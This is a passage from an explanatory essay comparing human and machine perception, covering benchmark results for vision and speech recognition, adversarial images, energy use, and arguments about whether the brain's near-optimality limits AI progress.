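| Observer's strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best criterion | 81% |
| Always reports a target | 80% |
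| Lowers the criterion half as far as is best | 79% |
| Does not lower the criterion | 69% |

An observer who goes halfway is clearly not following the best rule but loses only about 2 percentage points, which gives people little reason to correct the error. A score close to the maximum is therefore poor evidence that they use the best rule, since even someone who ignored the screen would score 80 per cent.

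Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that explain behaviour across many tasks. In replies published with their review, Howes and Lewis defended optimality as a source of predictions, provided that the calculation of optimal behaviour includes the limits on what people can process. Summerfield and Li suggested that some apparent errors may be useful responses to noise in the brain's own computations. Rahnev and Denison answered that behaviour is sensible but not optimal overall.

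The replies are persuasive when separate experiments establish the limits they rely on. If a theorist adds a new limit to explain each new error, the theory is no more testable than the explanations of the bluebirds.

Researchers also disagree about where the errors come from. In many models, they come from random noise in the brain. Beck and colleagues (2012), in *Not noisy, just wrong*, argue that the main cause in complex tasks is usually the brain's wrong or simplified model of how its input arises. Averaging over many neurons can reduce noise, but it doesn't correct a wrong model.

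For example, suppose an observer estimates a distance from two cues, whose errors have variances of 1 and 9. The best estimate gives the first cue nine times as much weight as the second, and has an error variance of 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes that the cues are equally reliable will average them, which gives an error variance of 2.5. This observer's answers vary more from trial to trial, as they would if the brain were noisier, even though the brain has added no noise.

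An experimenter can test whether errors come from noise in the brain or from a wrong model by showing exactly the same noisy picture twice. Noise in the brain should often produce different answers, while a wrong model should produce the same mistake both times. In Harris and Parker's work on depth perception, random variation in the observers explained almost none of the lost efficiency, which fits the argument that wrong models matter more than noise.

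However, a wrong model does not always hurt performance much. In *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, Caballero, Lepora and Gurney (2015) simulated a mechanism that makes decisions from the intervals between spikes. The mechanism still worked well when it assumed the wrong statistical distribution for those intervals.

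## Do machines already see and hear better than people?

Machines already achieve some of the improvement over human performance that an ideal observer shows is possible. The best cameras detect a larger share of the light that reaches them than eyes do. The best programs match or beat people at recognising distorted objects and at transcribing English speech in noise. But AI models in 2026 still fail at some visual tasks that nearly any adult can do, such as counting.

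### What makes a comparison fair?

People and machines rarely get exactly the same input. A speech recogniser receives a whole recording as a file, while a listener usually hears it once. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) therefore let listeners replay each sentence as often as they liked.

Whether a machine seems better than people also depends on the listeners' experience. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser tuned to one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight people who didn't know the speaker made more errors than there were characters to transcribe, while four of the speaker's assistants had an average error rate of 71 per cent. The recogniser did better than the strangers but worse than the best and most experienced assistant, who had an error rate of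 42 per cent.

The usual score for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If a transcript of a ten-word sentence has two wrong words and one extra word, the error rate is 30 per cent. Accuracy is 100 per cent minus this rate, so it is negative when there are more errors than words in the sentence. The speech recogniser Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found one recording on which its accuracy was −2,061 per cent. They counted negative scores as zero so that a few such failures would not dominate the average.

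The choice of questions can also decide the result. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for AI models. People could also zoom in, while some models received resized images. However, a model got credit if any of its three attempts was right, so a model with a 40 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would score 78 per cent. The test can reveal models' weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they make mistakes in everyday use.

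### Cameras and eyes

*Single-Photon Counting CMOS Detectors for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Alexani, Gallagher and Figer, 2026) reports measurements of a 9.4-megapixel camera chip that can count single photons. The chip detected 88 per cent of the blue-green photons that reached it. The eye loses more than half of the light before it reaches the retina, and by the earlier estimates for rods, only about 31 per cent of the blue-green photons that do reach the retina produce a signal. A camera's lens also loses some light, but an engineer can make the lens larger. A lens 70 millimetres wide collects 100 times as much light as a pupil 7 millimetres wide.

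Cameras also detect wavelengths that people can't see. Human vision covers roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, while Alexani and colleagues have used this type of chip to photograph galaxies and stars through filters from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared.

The eye does better when it has to respond quickly in the dark. Heat produces a false signal in each pixel of the cooled chip about once every 33 minutes, compared with once every 3 minutes in a rod. But the chip's electronics add noise every time they read a pixel. When this noise is 0.2 electrons, close to what Alexani and colleagues measured, about 0.6 per cent of readings give the wrong number of photons. At 2.5 readings a second, each pixel miscounts photons about once a minute.

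Faster readings are noisier. *The ORCA-TWIN qCMOS Experiment I* (2025) describes a camera that takes 25 frames a second with 0.3 electrons of noise. At that noise level, about 5 per cent of readings are wrong, so each pixel makes more than one error a second. Rods have other kinds of noise that this comparison leaves out, but they produce false photon signals far less often, even at body temperature. Astronomers can take fewer readings by using long exposures, but an animal watching for predators can't.

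A machine can also control how it gathers light. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, trained a system to identify simple pictures of clothing by shining a series of patterns on them. For each pattern, a detector recorded only whether any light arrived. The team trained the patterns together with the program that interprets the detections, and included photon noise in the training. With an average of 4.9 detected photons per picture, the system chose correctly among ten categories 73 per cent of the time. With 17 photons, it was right 82 per cent of the time. Ordinary images of the same objects rapidly lose information about the category as the number of photons drops below about 10,000 to 100,000.

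Ma and colleagues did not test people. A person would also have to identify the object from whatever light arrived, without choosing the patterns. The result shows how much a machine can gain by collecting only the information it needs.

### Microphones and ears

Microphones can cover a wider range of frequencies than human ears. People hear from about 20 to 20,000 Hz, while biologists use microphones to record bat calls at much higher frequencies. A device can also combine dozens of microphones to pick out sound from one direction.

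It is less clear that microphones are more sensitive than ears. A good studio microphone produces internal noise equivalent to a sound of about 5 decibels, while a young adult can hear a tone of around 0 decibels. But the microphone's noise is spread over many frequencies, and a computer listening for a pure tone can filter out most of it, much as the cochlea does. So we can't tell from these figures whether the microphone or the ear is closer to the physical limit.

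### Recognising objects

Claims that machines match human vision go back to 2015, when Microsoft researchers tested a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right category for 4.94 per cent of photographs, compared with 5.1 per cent for a person. That human score came from one trained volunteer, and many of the categories were dog breeds. People remained much better than machines at recognising distorted images for years afterwards.

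In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding comparison, between 19 students and 58 vision models. Networks trained on pictures from the web have already seen blur and other common distortions, so the team invented six that were unlikely to appear there. For example, one rebuilt each picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covered it with geometric shapes. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. They completed 11,400 trials and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

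The table compares the best person with the best model for each distortion. The last two columns show the accuracy of one large network before and after training on 336,000 images with these distortions.

| Distortion | Best model compared with best person | Network before training | Network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Similar | 45% | 81% |
| Glitches | Similar | 70% | 97% |
| Vertical lines | Similar, but people win at the strongest level | 51% | 94% |
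| Geometric shapes | Much better | 64% | 90% |
| Stickers | Much better | 25% | 67% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | Much better | 88% | 98% |

The comparison favours machines slightly, because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people. The time limit may also have made people do worse. Still, the best models had clearly caught up at this task. The gains from training show that the distorted pictures contained a lot of information the network had not been using. People might also improve with as much practice.

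Networks and people made mistakes on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with a score called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they should agree on 68 per cent of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.38. Between networks and people, κ ranged from about 0 to 0.4, which suggests that the networks rely partly on different clues from people, probably including the background.

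### Understanding speech

Early claims of human-level speech recognition often came from tests on speech much like the machine's training data. Newer recognisers also work well on unfamiliar recordings. de Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings of about 11 seconds each, which they could pause and replay. In the noisy recordings, the speech ranged from slightly weaker than the noise to ten times as powerful.

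| Listener | Word accuracy in quiet | Word accuracy in noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| wav2vec2, an older recogniser | 96.1% | 70.2% |

People made almost three times as many errors in noise as Parakeet did. The listeners came from diverse backgrounds, so unfamiliarity with English might explain some of the gap, but it can't fully explain machines' success. UZH's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff's test of machines against native British listeners. Whisper large-v3 beat these listeners in every condition except recorded pub noise, where it equalled them. When unsure, people tended to write down fragments, while Whisper often filled the gaps with wrong words.

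Machines have more trouble than people recognising speech in rooms with echoes. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, used sentences from clinical hearing tests to measure how much noise Whisper and people could tolerate while still recognising half the words. In German, with echoes, Whisper needed the speech to be at least 5.9 decibels stronger relative to the noise than people did, so it could tolerate at most about a quarter as much noise power. Part of the difference may come from the input, because people can compare sounds at their two ears, while Whisper takes a single channel.

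The largest version of Whisper performed like a person with mild hearing loss, even on unpredictable American English sentences without echoes. But Hoffner and colleagues estimate, based on the gap between languages, that it can outperform people with normal hearing in echo-free English.

The machines' advantage is also smaller in languages with less training data. Aldholmi tested Whisper and human listeners on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding a plane. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, Whisper recognised 55 per cent of the words and sighted listeners 60 per cent, although the difference across all noise levels was not statistically significant. Blind listeners recognised 85 per cent, and they may be a better guide than the average listener to what human hearing can achieve.

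Following one voice among several used to be a clear human strength. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) played 40 people two stories at once, one read by a man and the other by a woman, and told them which speaker to follow. Each story lasted about three minutes. The listeners then answered four-option questions about both stories.

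| Share of correct answers | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, story they followed | 72.5% | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, story it was told to follow | 87.8% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio, story it was told to follow | 85.8% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| People, other story | 60.4% | 59.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, other story | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

English was the listeners' second language, which explains their lower score in it. In their native languages, Hindi or Kannada, they beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model also did almost as well on the other story as on the one it was supposed to follow. The test partly measures memory, though, because people had to remember three minutes of speech.

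*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about machines. It found that machine transcripts of overlapping voices were mostly unintelligible and that error rates exceeded 80 per cent in heavy noise. But it tested only nine people and took some of its human scores from earlier studies. A program that separated the voices before transcription greatly improved the machine's results, so the failure was not inherent to machine hearing.

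Complete products can fail even when they contain a good recogniser. According to *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), current dictation systems make errors on only 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of words in normal speech, but four of them leave out 7 to 31 per cent of whispered words. In one test, a speech detector discarded much of the whispering before it reached the recogniser, Whisper. Another version of Whisper made errors on only 2.1 per cent of whispered words.

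### Counting, following lines and judging depth

Large AI models that accept images can answer difficult questions about charts and science diagrams, but they do badly on some tasks that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. The tasks include counting regions or loops, following a tangled rope, and finding small differences between shapes. A program generated each layout, so the correct answer was known, and an image model then made the layout look like a photograph.

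Three people answered all 85 questions at their own pace and averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent and got every question wrong on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code did better, at 24.7 to 50.6 per cent, but they often failed to detect errors in their code's analysis of the picture.

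Newer models are much better at some of these skills. On HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 28 per cent of the line-tracing questions correctly and the newer GPT-6 Astra answered 84 per cent, when given three attempts. Counting has improved less. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6 per cent overall but 27.5 per cent on counting, which was the best counting score of the eight models. When asked to count the 106 rings of a particular colour in a picture, it answered 56, 78 and 121.

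Results on three-dimensional scenes are similarly mixed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports an average of 70.0 per cent for people and 51.5 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. Always giving the most common answer would score 36.7 per cent. The best models beat people at judging whether an object would fit in a container. But when asked for the exact count for every colour, people scored 93.3 per cent and the best model 7.2 per cent.

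Many counting errors arise after a model has recognised the objects. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) cut single shapes out of pictures and asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether each belonged to the group it had to count. Most of the model's counting errors did not come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) tested reading and counting separately by asking models to transcribe a diagram and to answer questions about it, such as how many paths it contained. Most of the Gemini models read small diagrams correctly but miscounted. For the main model tested, the odds of an exact answer fell by a factor of 2.38 with each tenfold increase in the correct answer. When that model could run code and had an exact description of the diagram, it counted correctly even on 10 by 10 grids.

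With code available, reading the picture became the harder step. The model read 57 of 96 large grids exactly when it looked at the upright picture again, and 86 when it looked at a rotated copy and checked close-up views. A second look therefore helps most when it provides different information. However, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that cropping and zooming helped models find clues they had missed but did not help them judge depth, because the close-up still showed the scene from the same viewpoint.

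Models can also misread a picture by substituting what they expect to see. HumanSightBench includes a cartoon speech bubble containing the made-up word "cirto". All four leading models examined read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. Substituting a likely word would usually help with blurred text, but it is a mistake when the task is to copy the letters exactly.

### Information that people don't notice

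Machines can also find information in pictures that nobody expected to be there. In 2018, a Google team led by Ryan Poplin trained a network on retinal photographs from about 284,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs contained information about a patient's sex.

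A network could do this by combining many small differences. Suppose one feature of the retina differs so slightly between men and women that it gives a d′ of 0.27. Anyone relying on it alone would be right about 58 per cent of the time. Combining 100 such features, if they varied independently, would multiply d′ by the square root of 100, raising it to 2.7 and accuracy to about 97 per cent. Real features overlap, so a network would probably need more of them.

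Doctors had no reason to learn these differences, because they already know the patient's sex. The network was given the correct answer for every photograph and adjusted itself to use whatever predicted it. Its success shows that people don't use all the useful information in the photographs, but it doesn't show that their eyes can't detect it.

### Adversarial images

Changes that people barely notice can fool networks. In 2014, Google researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Images altered on purpose to cause such errors are called adversarial images.

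Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a network adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, giving each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by 1 unit typically changes the total by about 1, because most of the changes cancel. But if an attacker brightens the positively weighted pixels and darkens the negatively weighted ones by 1 unit each, the total rises by 100.

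An attacker can use a network's weights to calculate small changes to an image that will fool the network. Nobody can do the same for a human brain, so people may be less robust than they seem. Google researchers reported in 2018 that images designed to fool several networks also influenced people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. When people have more time to look, they are still much harder to fool with small changes than networks are.

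Training on adversarial images makes networks more robust and may make them rely on features closer to the ones people use. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for heavily altered images that a network still treats as equivalent to the original. When asked to place each image in one of 12 categories, people recognised the images produced with a robust network significantly more often than those produced with a standard one.

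### Data and energy

People learn speech from far less data than the best speech recognisers do. The version of Whisper that beat British listeners was trained on more than 500 years of continuous speech, according to UZH. A child who heard speech for 12 hours every day would hear 2.5 years of it by the age of five, or about 1/200 as much. Whisper learned many languages, but the child also learns to speak and to understand the words.

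The difference in vision is harder to measure. The network in the table of distortions was first trained on about 2 billion captioned images. A child who looks at three places a second for 12 hours a day makes about 240 million glances in five years. The network's collection is only about eight times larger, but most of the child's glances show the same few rooms and people, and hardly any come with a caption. On the other hand, a child can move around objects and touch them, and starts with a visual system already shaped by evolution.

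People also needed little preparation for the distorted pictures. They completed only two warm-up blocks before the experiment. The network needed hundreds of thousands of examples to reach its highest scores, but the best models matched people without that extra training.

The brain probably still uses less energy for comparable visual work. A large image classifier from 2021 needs about 2.6 trillion operations per picture. On hardware that performs 2 trillion operations per joule, classifying ten pictures a second takes 13 watts. The whole brain uses about 20 watts, which also covers hearing, memory and movement. Its visual areas also track motion and depth as well as identifying objects. Smaller classifiers need much less power, so the size of the brain's advantage depends on the network and the task.

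## Does a near-optimal brain limit what engineers can build?

Machines already beat people at some kinds of seeing and hearing, so human performance is not a general ceiling. Forecasters of AI are interested in a broader claim, that machines can't become much better than brains because brains are already near-optimal for the resources they use. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. Early perception, meaning the work of the retina, the cochlea and areas such as V1, is near-optimal for the resources it uses.
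2. So is the rest of the brain.
3. Machines face the same constraints as brains.
4. The measure on which brains do well is the one that engineers care about.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Cannell's version of the argument

*Brain Efficiency* defends this view in the most detail. Cannell judges the retina near-optimal at filtering and compressing images, given tight limits on energy, space and delay. Cannell also considers V1 highly efficient at detecting simple regularities, and notes that networks trained on natural images nearly always learn V1-like features in their first layers.

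Cannell extends the argument from V1 to the whole brain by treating the cortex as a single general learning system. On this view, the visual areas handle vision only because they receive signals from the eyes, and they would learn to process sound if they received signals from the ears. Evidence that the cortex is efficient at vision would then be evidence that it is efficient in general.

People can recognise a complex image in about 100 milliseconds, and each step of neural processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only about ten steps. Cannell infers that the brain's circuits use close to the fewest steps possible, and that a machine that thinks as fast as its hardware allows would therefore have to be organised like a brain.

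If all this is right, computers that match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve, so progress should then slow. AI could still be powerful. In 2022 Cannell estimated that, with the right algorithms, about 1,000 graphics chips could train a brain-sized model in a month for around $1 million and then run 1,000 copies of it. Each copy would use about a kilowatt, or 100 times Cannell's figure for the brain.

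Cannell's argument also omits two large groups of abilities. It covers only tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and Cannell accepts that brains are probably inefficient at newer ones, such as multiplying large numbers. It also leaves out the efficiency of methods people learn, including those they use to discover physical theories or design AI algorithms. These abilities are among the most important for how fast AI improves, so the argument would leave that question open even if it were entirely correct.

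### From the eye to the whole brain

Some of the evidence that early perception is near-optimal is good, such as the evidence on the wiring of the macaque's retina. But it only shows what is near-optimal given the animal's own parts, including an eye that loses most of its light. For the primary visual cortex (V1), researchers haven't even agreed on what is being optimized.

The claim is harder to extend to the rest of the brain. A general learning system can be excellent at one task and poor at another, because any learning method suits some kinds of pattern better than others. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec reached the opposite conclusion to Cannell. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficient at those tasks. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec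 thought the brain was poorly organised for it.

If Moravec is right, machines should overtake people more easily at reasoning than at perception and movement. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* describes a similar pattern, in which AI systems can prove mathematical theorems and pass the bar exam, but none can stalk an antelope or spin a web. Evolution may not fully explain this, since engineers also have far more text to train on than recordings of antelope hunts.

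Differences between people raise a similar doubt. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* mention the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who achieved far more than most people with brains that presumably used about as much energy. Cannell replies that such people show a brain can learn efficient ways to handle numbers, although evolution never selected for that skill. This is consistent with Cannell's argument, but it also means that most brains use methods well short of the best their hardware could run.

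The small number of steps in vision also does not show that the brain uses few neurons or little energy at each step. Cannell acknowledges that the size of the brain's circuits is harder to judge than their speed.

### Constraints that machines escape

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists constraints that evolution faced and engineers can often avoid. A brain has to fit inside a head, run on the energy in food, and grow and maintain itself. It has to work with slow, unreliable parts, and evolution can't redesign it from scratch.

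The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in a genome. Moravec (1998) notes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the human genome has only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Genes can't specify every connection, so each person has to learn a great deal from the beginning. A computer program needs to learn only once, because engineers can copy the result.

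Copying a trained machine can make up for very inefficient learning. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Suppose a machine needs 10,000 times as much energy to learn the same things, and its makers then run a million copies. Training then takes 35 kilowatt-hours per copy, a hundredth of what the brain used.

Fast hardware can also use algorithms that would be too slow on neurons. One of Cannell's commenters imagines a way to process images that needs fewer operations overall but must run 1,000 of them in sequence. At 10 milliseconds a step, neurons would take 10 seconds, too slow for an animal avoiding a predator. At a microsecond a step, a chip would take a thousandth of a second. The commenter compares this to a programmer who has to calculate the sine of an angle. A programmer with only two clock cycles has to look up the answer in a huge stored table,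 but one with 200 cycles can calculate it using almost no memory.

Cannell answers that long chains of steps usually waste energy moving data between memory and processor, and that graphics chips outperform ordinary processors at AI by doing many calculations in parallel. This argument is strong for calculations that use a lot of stored data, but not for ones like finding a sine, which need very little. A machine can also combine a large parallel network with a small, fast serial processor. AI agents that write and run code already do something similar, which helps them on some of the visual tasks that other models fail.

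### The limit set by the sensor

One constraint applies to every machine. If S is the fact that an engineer wants to find out, X is a sensor's reading and Y is anything that a computer calculates from X alone, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X)

Processing a reading can't add information about the world that the reading didn't contain. In the earlier task of comparing two patches with averages of 100 and 120 dots, an ideal observer is right 92 per cent of the time, so no computer that receives only those patches can do better on average.

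The limit depends on the input. Given four independent pairs of patches with the same average densities, the ideal observer's d′ doubles from 2 to 4, and its accuracy rises to 99.8 per cent. Engineers can get more evidence by using a larger lens, adding microphones or recording for longer. A machine that stores images can also compare today's with yesterday's.

Training data can teach a machine what a picture implies, though it adds no information to the picture itself. The ideal observer's score is calculated by assuming complete knowledge of how the dots vary, which real observers rarely have. The network that learned to tell men's retinas from women's used information that had always been in the photographs.

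Measurements of human efficiency therefore show how much better than us a machine could do with the same input. A machine could improve on human performance much more in judging depth, for example, than in detecting symmetry.

### How much does energy matter?

Even if brains do more per joule than any machine could, engineers may not need to match that efficiency. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries.

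In reply to commenters on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that power and cooling for a human-level AI would cost about $2,000 a year, and agreed that this cost would probably not be the main obstacle to the first such systems. Cannell still expects energy to limit how many of them can run. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and 3.5 billion one-kilowatt machines would use all of it.

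A limit on the number of machines is much weaker than a limit on what each can do. Another commenter argues that AI could improve quickly through better code, more training or more chips, and that new, more efficient chips would be the slowest route. Cannell agrees that the main thing missing is knowledge of the right algorithms. Software could therefore keep improving after improvements in energy per operation had slowed.

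The brain's efficiency is a better guide to what is hard for robots than for data centres, because energy matters much more for machines that have to carry their own supply. A stationary robot with a 1-kilowatt-hour battery could power a 1-kilowatt computer for an hour, or a 20-watt one for 50 hours. Moving would shorten both times.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Flight is a useful test of this inference because animals do it very well and engineers have already built machines that do it too. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without landing, which is about as far as a Boeing 787-9 airliner can fly.

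The table gives rough figures for both. It assumes that the godwit weighed 500 grams at the start and burned 250 grams of fat, and that the airliner weighs 200 tonnes on average and burns 6 kilograms of fuel per kilometre.

| | Godwit | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Load | Only itself | About 300 passengers |
| Energy per kilometre | 0.7 kilojoules | 250,000 kilojoules |
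| Energy per kilometre for each kilogram in the air | 2 kilojoules | 1.3 kilojoules |

The airliner uses about 350,000 times as much energy per kilometre as the godwit, but slightly less per kilometre for each kilogram it keeps in the air, so even a comparison of energy use alone depends on what we count as useful work. The airliner can also carry 300 people and cross the Pacific in a day, which a godwit could not do with any amount of extra food.

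Machines of the godwit's size can't stay in the air nearly as long. A camera drone of about the same weight has to land after roughly half an hour. The godwit may well be near-optimal at long flights for a half-kilogram animal that runs on fat. The airliner flies faster and carries more because its designers could make it enormous, fuel it with kerosene, and rely on factories to build it and mechanics to repair it.

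Aircraft could improve in other ways before they matched birds' energy efficiency. In 1913, ten years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, a racing aeroplane exceeded 200 kilometres an hour, nearly twice the fastest speed measured for a swift in level flight. In 1903, birds' efficiency would have been a poor guide to when progress in aircraft would slow.

Thinking may not work like flight. Engineers know how to turn more fuel into more speed, but there is no equally simple rule for turning more electricity into better ideas. The comparison shows that an animal can be superb under its own constraints without limiting machines that don't share them, but it doesn't show how much better than a brain a machine could be.

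### Could there be a better third design?

Cannell's best reply to these objections is that brains and trained networks resemble each other. Evolution and engineering are very different ways of searching for a design, so if both arrive at similar solutions, such as Gabor-like filters, those solutions may be close to the best.

A critic in the discussion of *Brain Efficiency* objects that brains and today's networks could both be orders of magnitude less efficient than an undiscovered design. Cannell thinks this is unlikely because evolution has come close to the limit on many other measures, and because AI researchers tried many approaches before finding that neural networks worked best.

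The failure of those other approaches is evidence that a better design is not easy to find. But evolution and engineers didn't search fully independently, because engineers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. Both also improve a design mainly through many small changes, so they could miss the same alternatives.

A better method can go unnoticed for a long time, as one did in arithmetic. Children learn to multiply long numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. People used methods like this for thousands of years, and in 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that nothing could be substantially faster. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that replaces every four multiplications with three, then does the same on smaller and smaller pieces of the numbers. For two 1,024-digit numbers, it needs 59,049 single-digit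 multiplications instead of about a million. Nobody has shown that vision or reasoning has a similar shortcut, but agreement between existing methods can't rule one out.

### Estimating the brain's computing power from the retina

Forecasters have also used the retina to estimate how much computing a machine needs to match a brain. Moravec reasoned that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina should take

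1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. In the 1980s he had scaled up by neuron count instead and got 10¹³, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

Carlsmith repeated the exercise with two newer neural networks that predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells in response to natural images. He scaled the results up from the retina to the brain, which is between 1,000 and a million times as large, depending on whether size is measured by mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use.

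| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for the retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detections | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Network that predicts salamander cells | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Network that predicts primate cells | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The estimates for the brain differ by a factor of up to 100 million, partly because Moravec counted the computing needed to do the retina's job, or at least the part of it that engineers understood, while the newer networks have to reproduce the retina's spikes. Reproducing a device's inner workings can take far more computing than doing its job. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics chip with 20 billion transistors that runs at a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,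 when the chip performs about 10¹⁴.

All these estimates also assume that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram, neuron or joule as the retina. Moravec suspected that the retina does more than average, since vision matters so much for survival. If so, the estimates are too high. But the retina also learns less than the cortex and has fewer connections between its cells, so they could instead be too low.

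Carlsmith treats the retina as weak evidence and relies more on counting synapses and spikes. He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He doesn't treat this as the minimum, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's. A forecaster can use this figure as a rough guide to when hardware will be sufficient, but not as evidence that machines need brain-like designs or will stop improving once they reach it.

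### What engineers gain by copying biology

If early vision is a good design, copying it should improve machines. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) presents such copying as an alternative to building larger models with more data.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) puts fixed imitations of early vision in front of ordinary image classifiers. A retina stage adjusts for brightness and contrast and applies centre-surround filters, and a V1 stage applies Gabor filters. The rest of the network learns in the usual way. The table shows how much more accurate two classifiers became on small images with blur, noise and other distortions.

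| Stages added | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina only | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Retina and V1 | 18.1% | 20.7% |

These gains are relative, so a 20 per cent improvement would raise a score from 30 to 36 per cent. With both stages, accuracy on undistorted images fell by 3 to 4 per cent of its original value.

*Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025), a follow-up with larger images, reports a gain of 9.3 per cent on a combined test of distortions, changes of style and adversarial attacks. Training on deliberately altered pictures also makes networks more robust, but adding the biological stages to that training improved the score by a further 6.2 per cent, so the stages contribute something that the training doesn't. The classifiers learned from about a million photographs,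 however, and the result may not carry over to models that learn from billions.

Other attempts to copy the retina are harder to interpret. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) tested networks that imitate gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. After training with added noise, three such models classified 70 to 79 per cent of images correctly under a simple adversarial attack and 69 to 85 per cent under one that improves its changes step by step. The step-by-step attack usually does more damage, but two of the three models did better against it. This can happen when a defence hides information the attacker needs without making the network more robust. Piper and colleagues ran extra checks to rule this out for their own networks.

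Copying one stage of the brain's visual system in a neural network doesn't make the network's later stages brain-like. When people watch a natural video, their visual systems seem to represent its frames as points along a fairly straight path, which should make the next frame easier to predict. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) found that a front end resembling V1, the brain's primary visual cortex, straightened this path at first, but the path became much more curved at the stage that adds noise and stayed that way in later layers.

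Hand-built copies of brain circuits also do badly without learning. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) reports that features from HMAX, a classic model of the visual cortex with fixed connections, gave only 13.7 per cent accuracy on a test with 100 object categories. A network that learned under conditions more like an animal's did far better. In another experiment, a modern network's average accuracy on a set of recognition tests rose from 34.3 to 41.2 per cent when it learned from the centre of the view instead of whole video frames. The full method, which also uses the fact that objects tend to stay in view from one moment to the next, reached 43.0 per cent. Engineers may therefore gain more from copying how animals gather experience than from copying their brain circuits.

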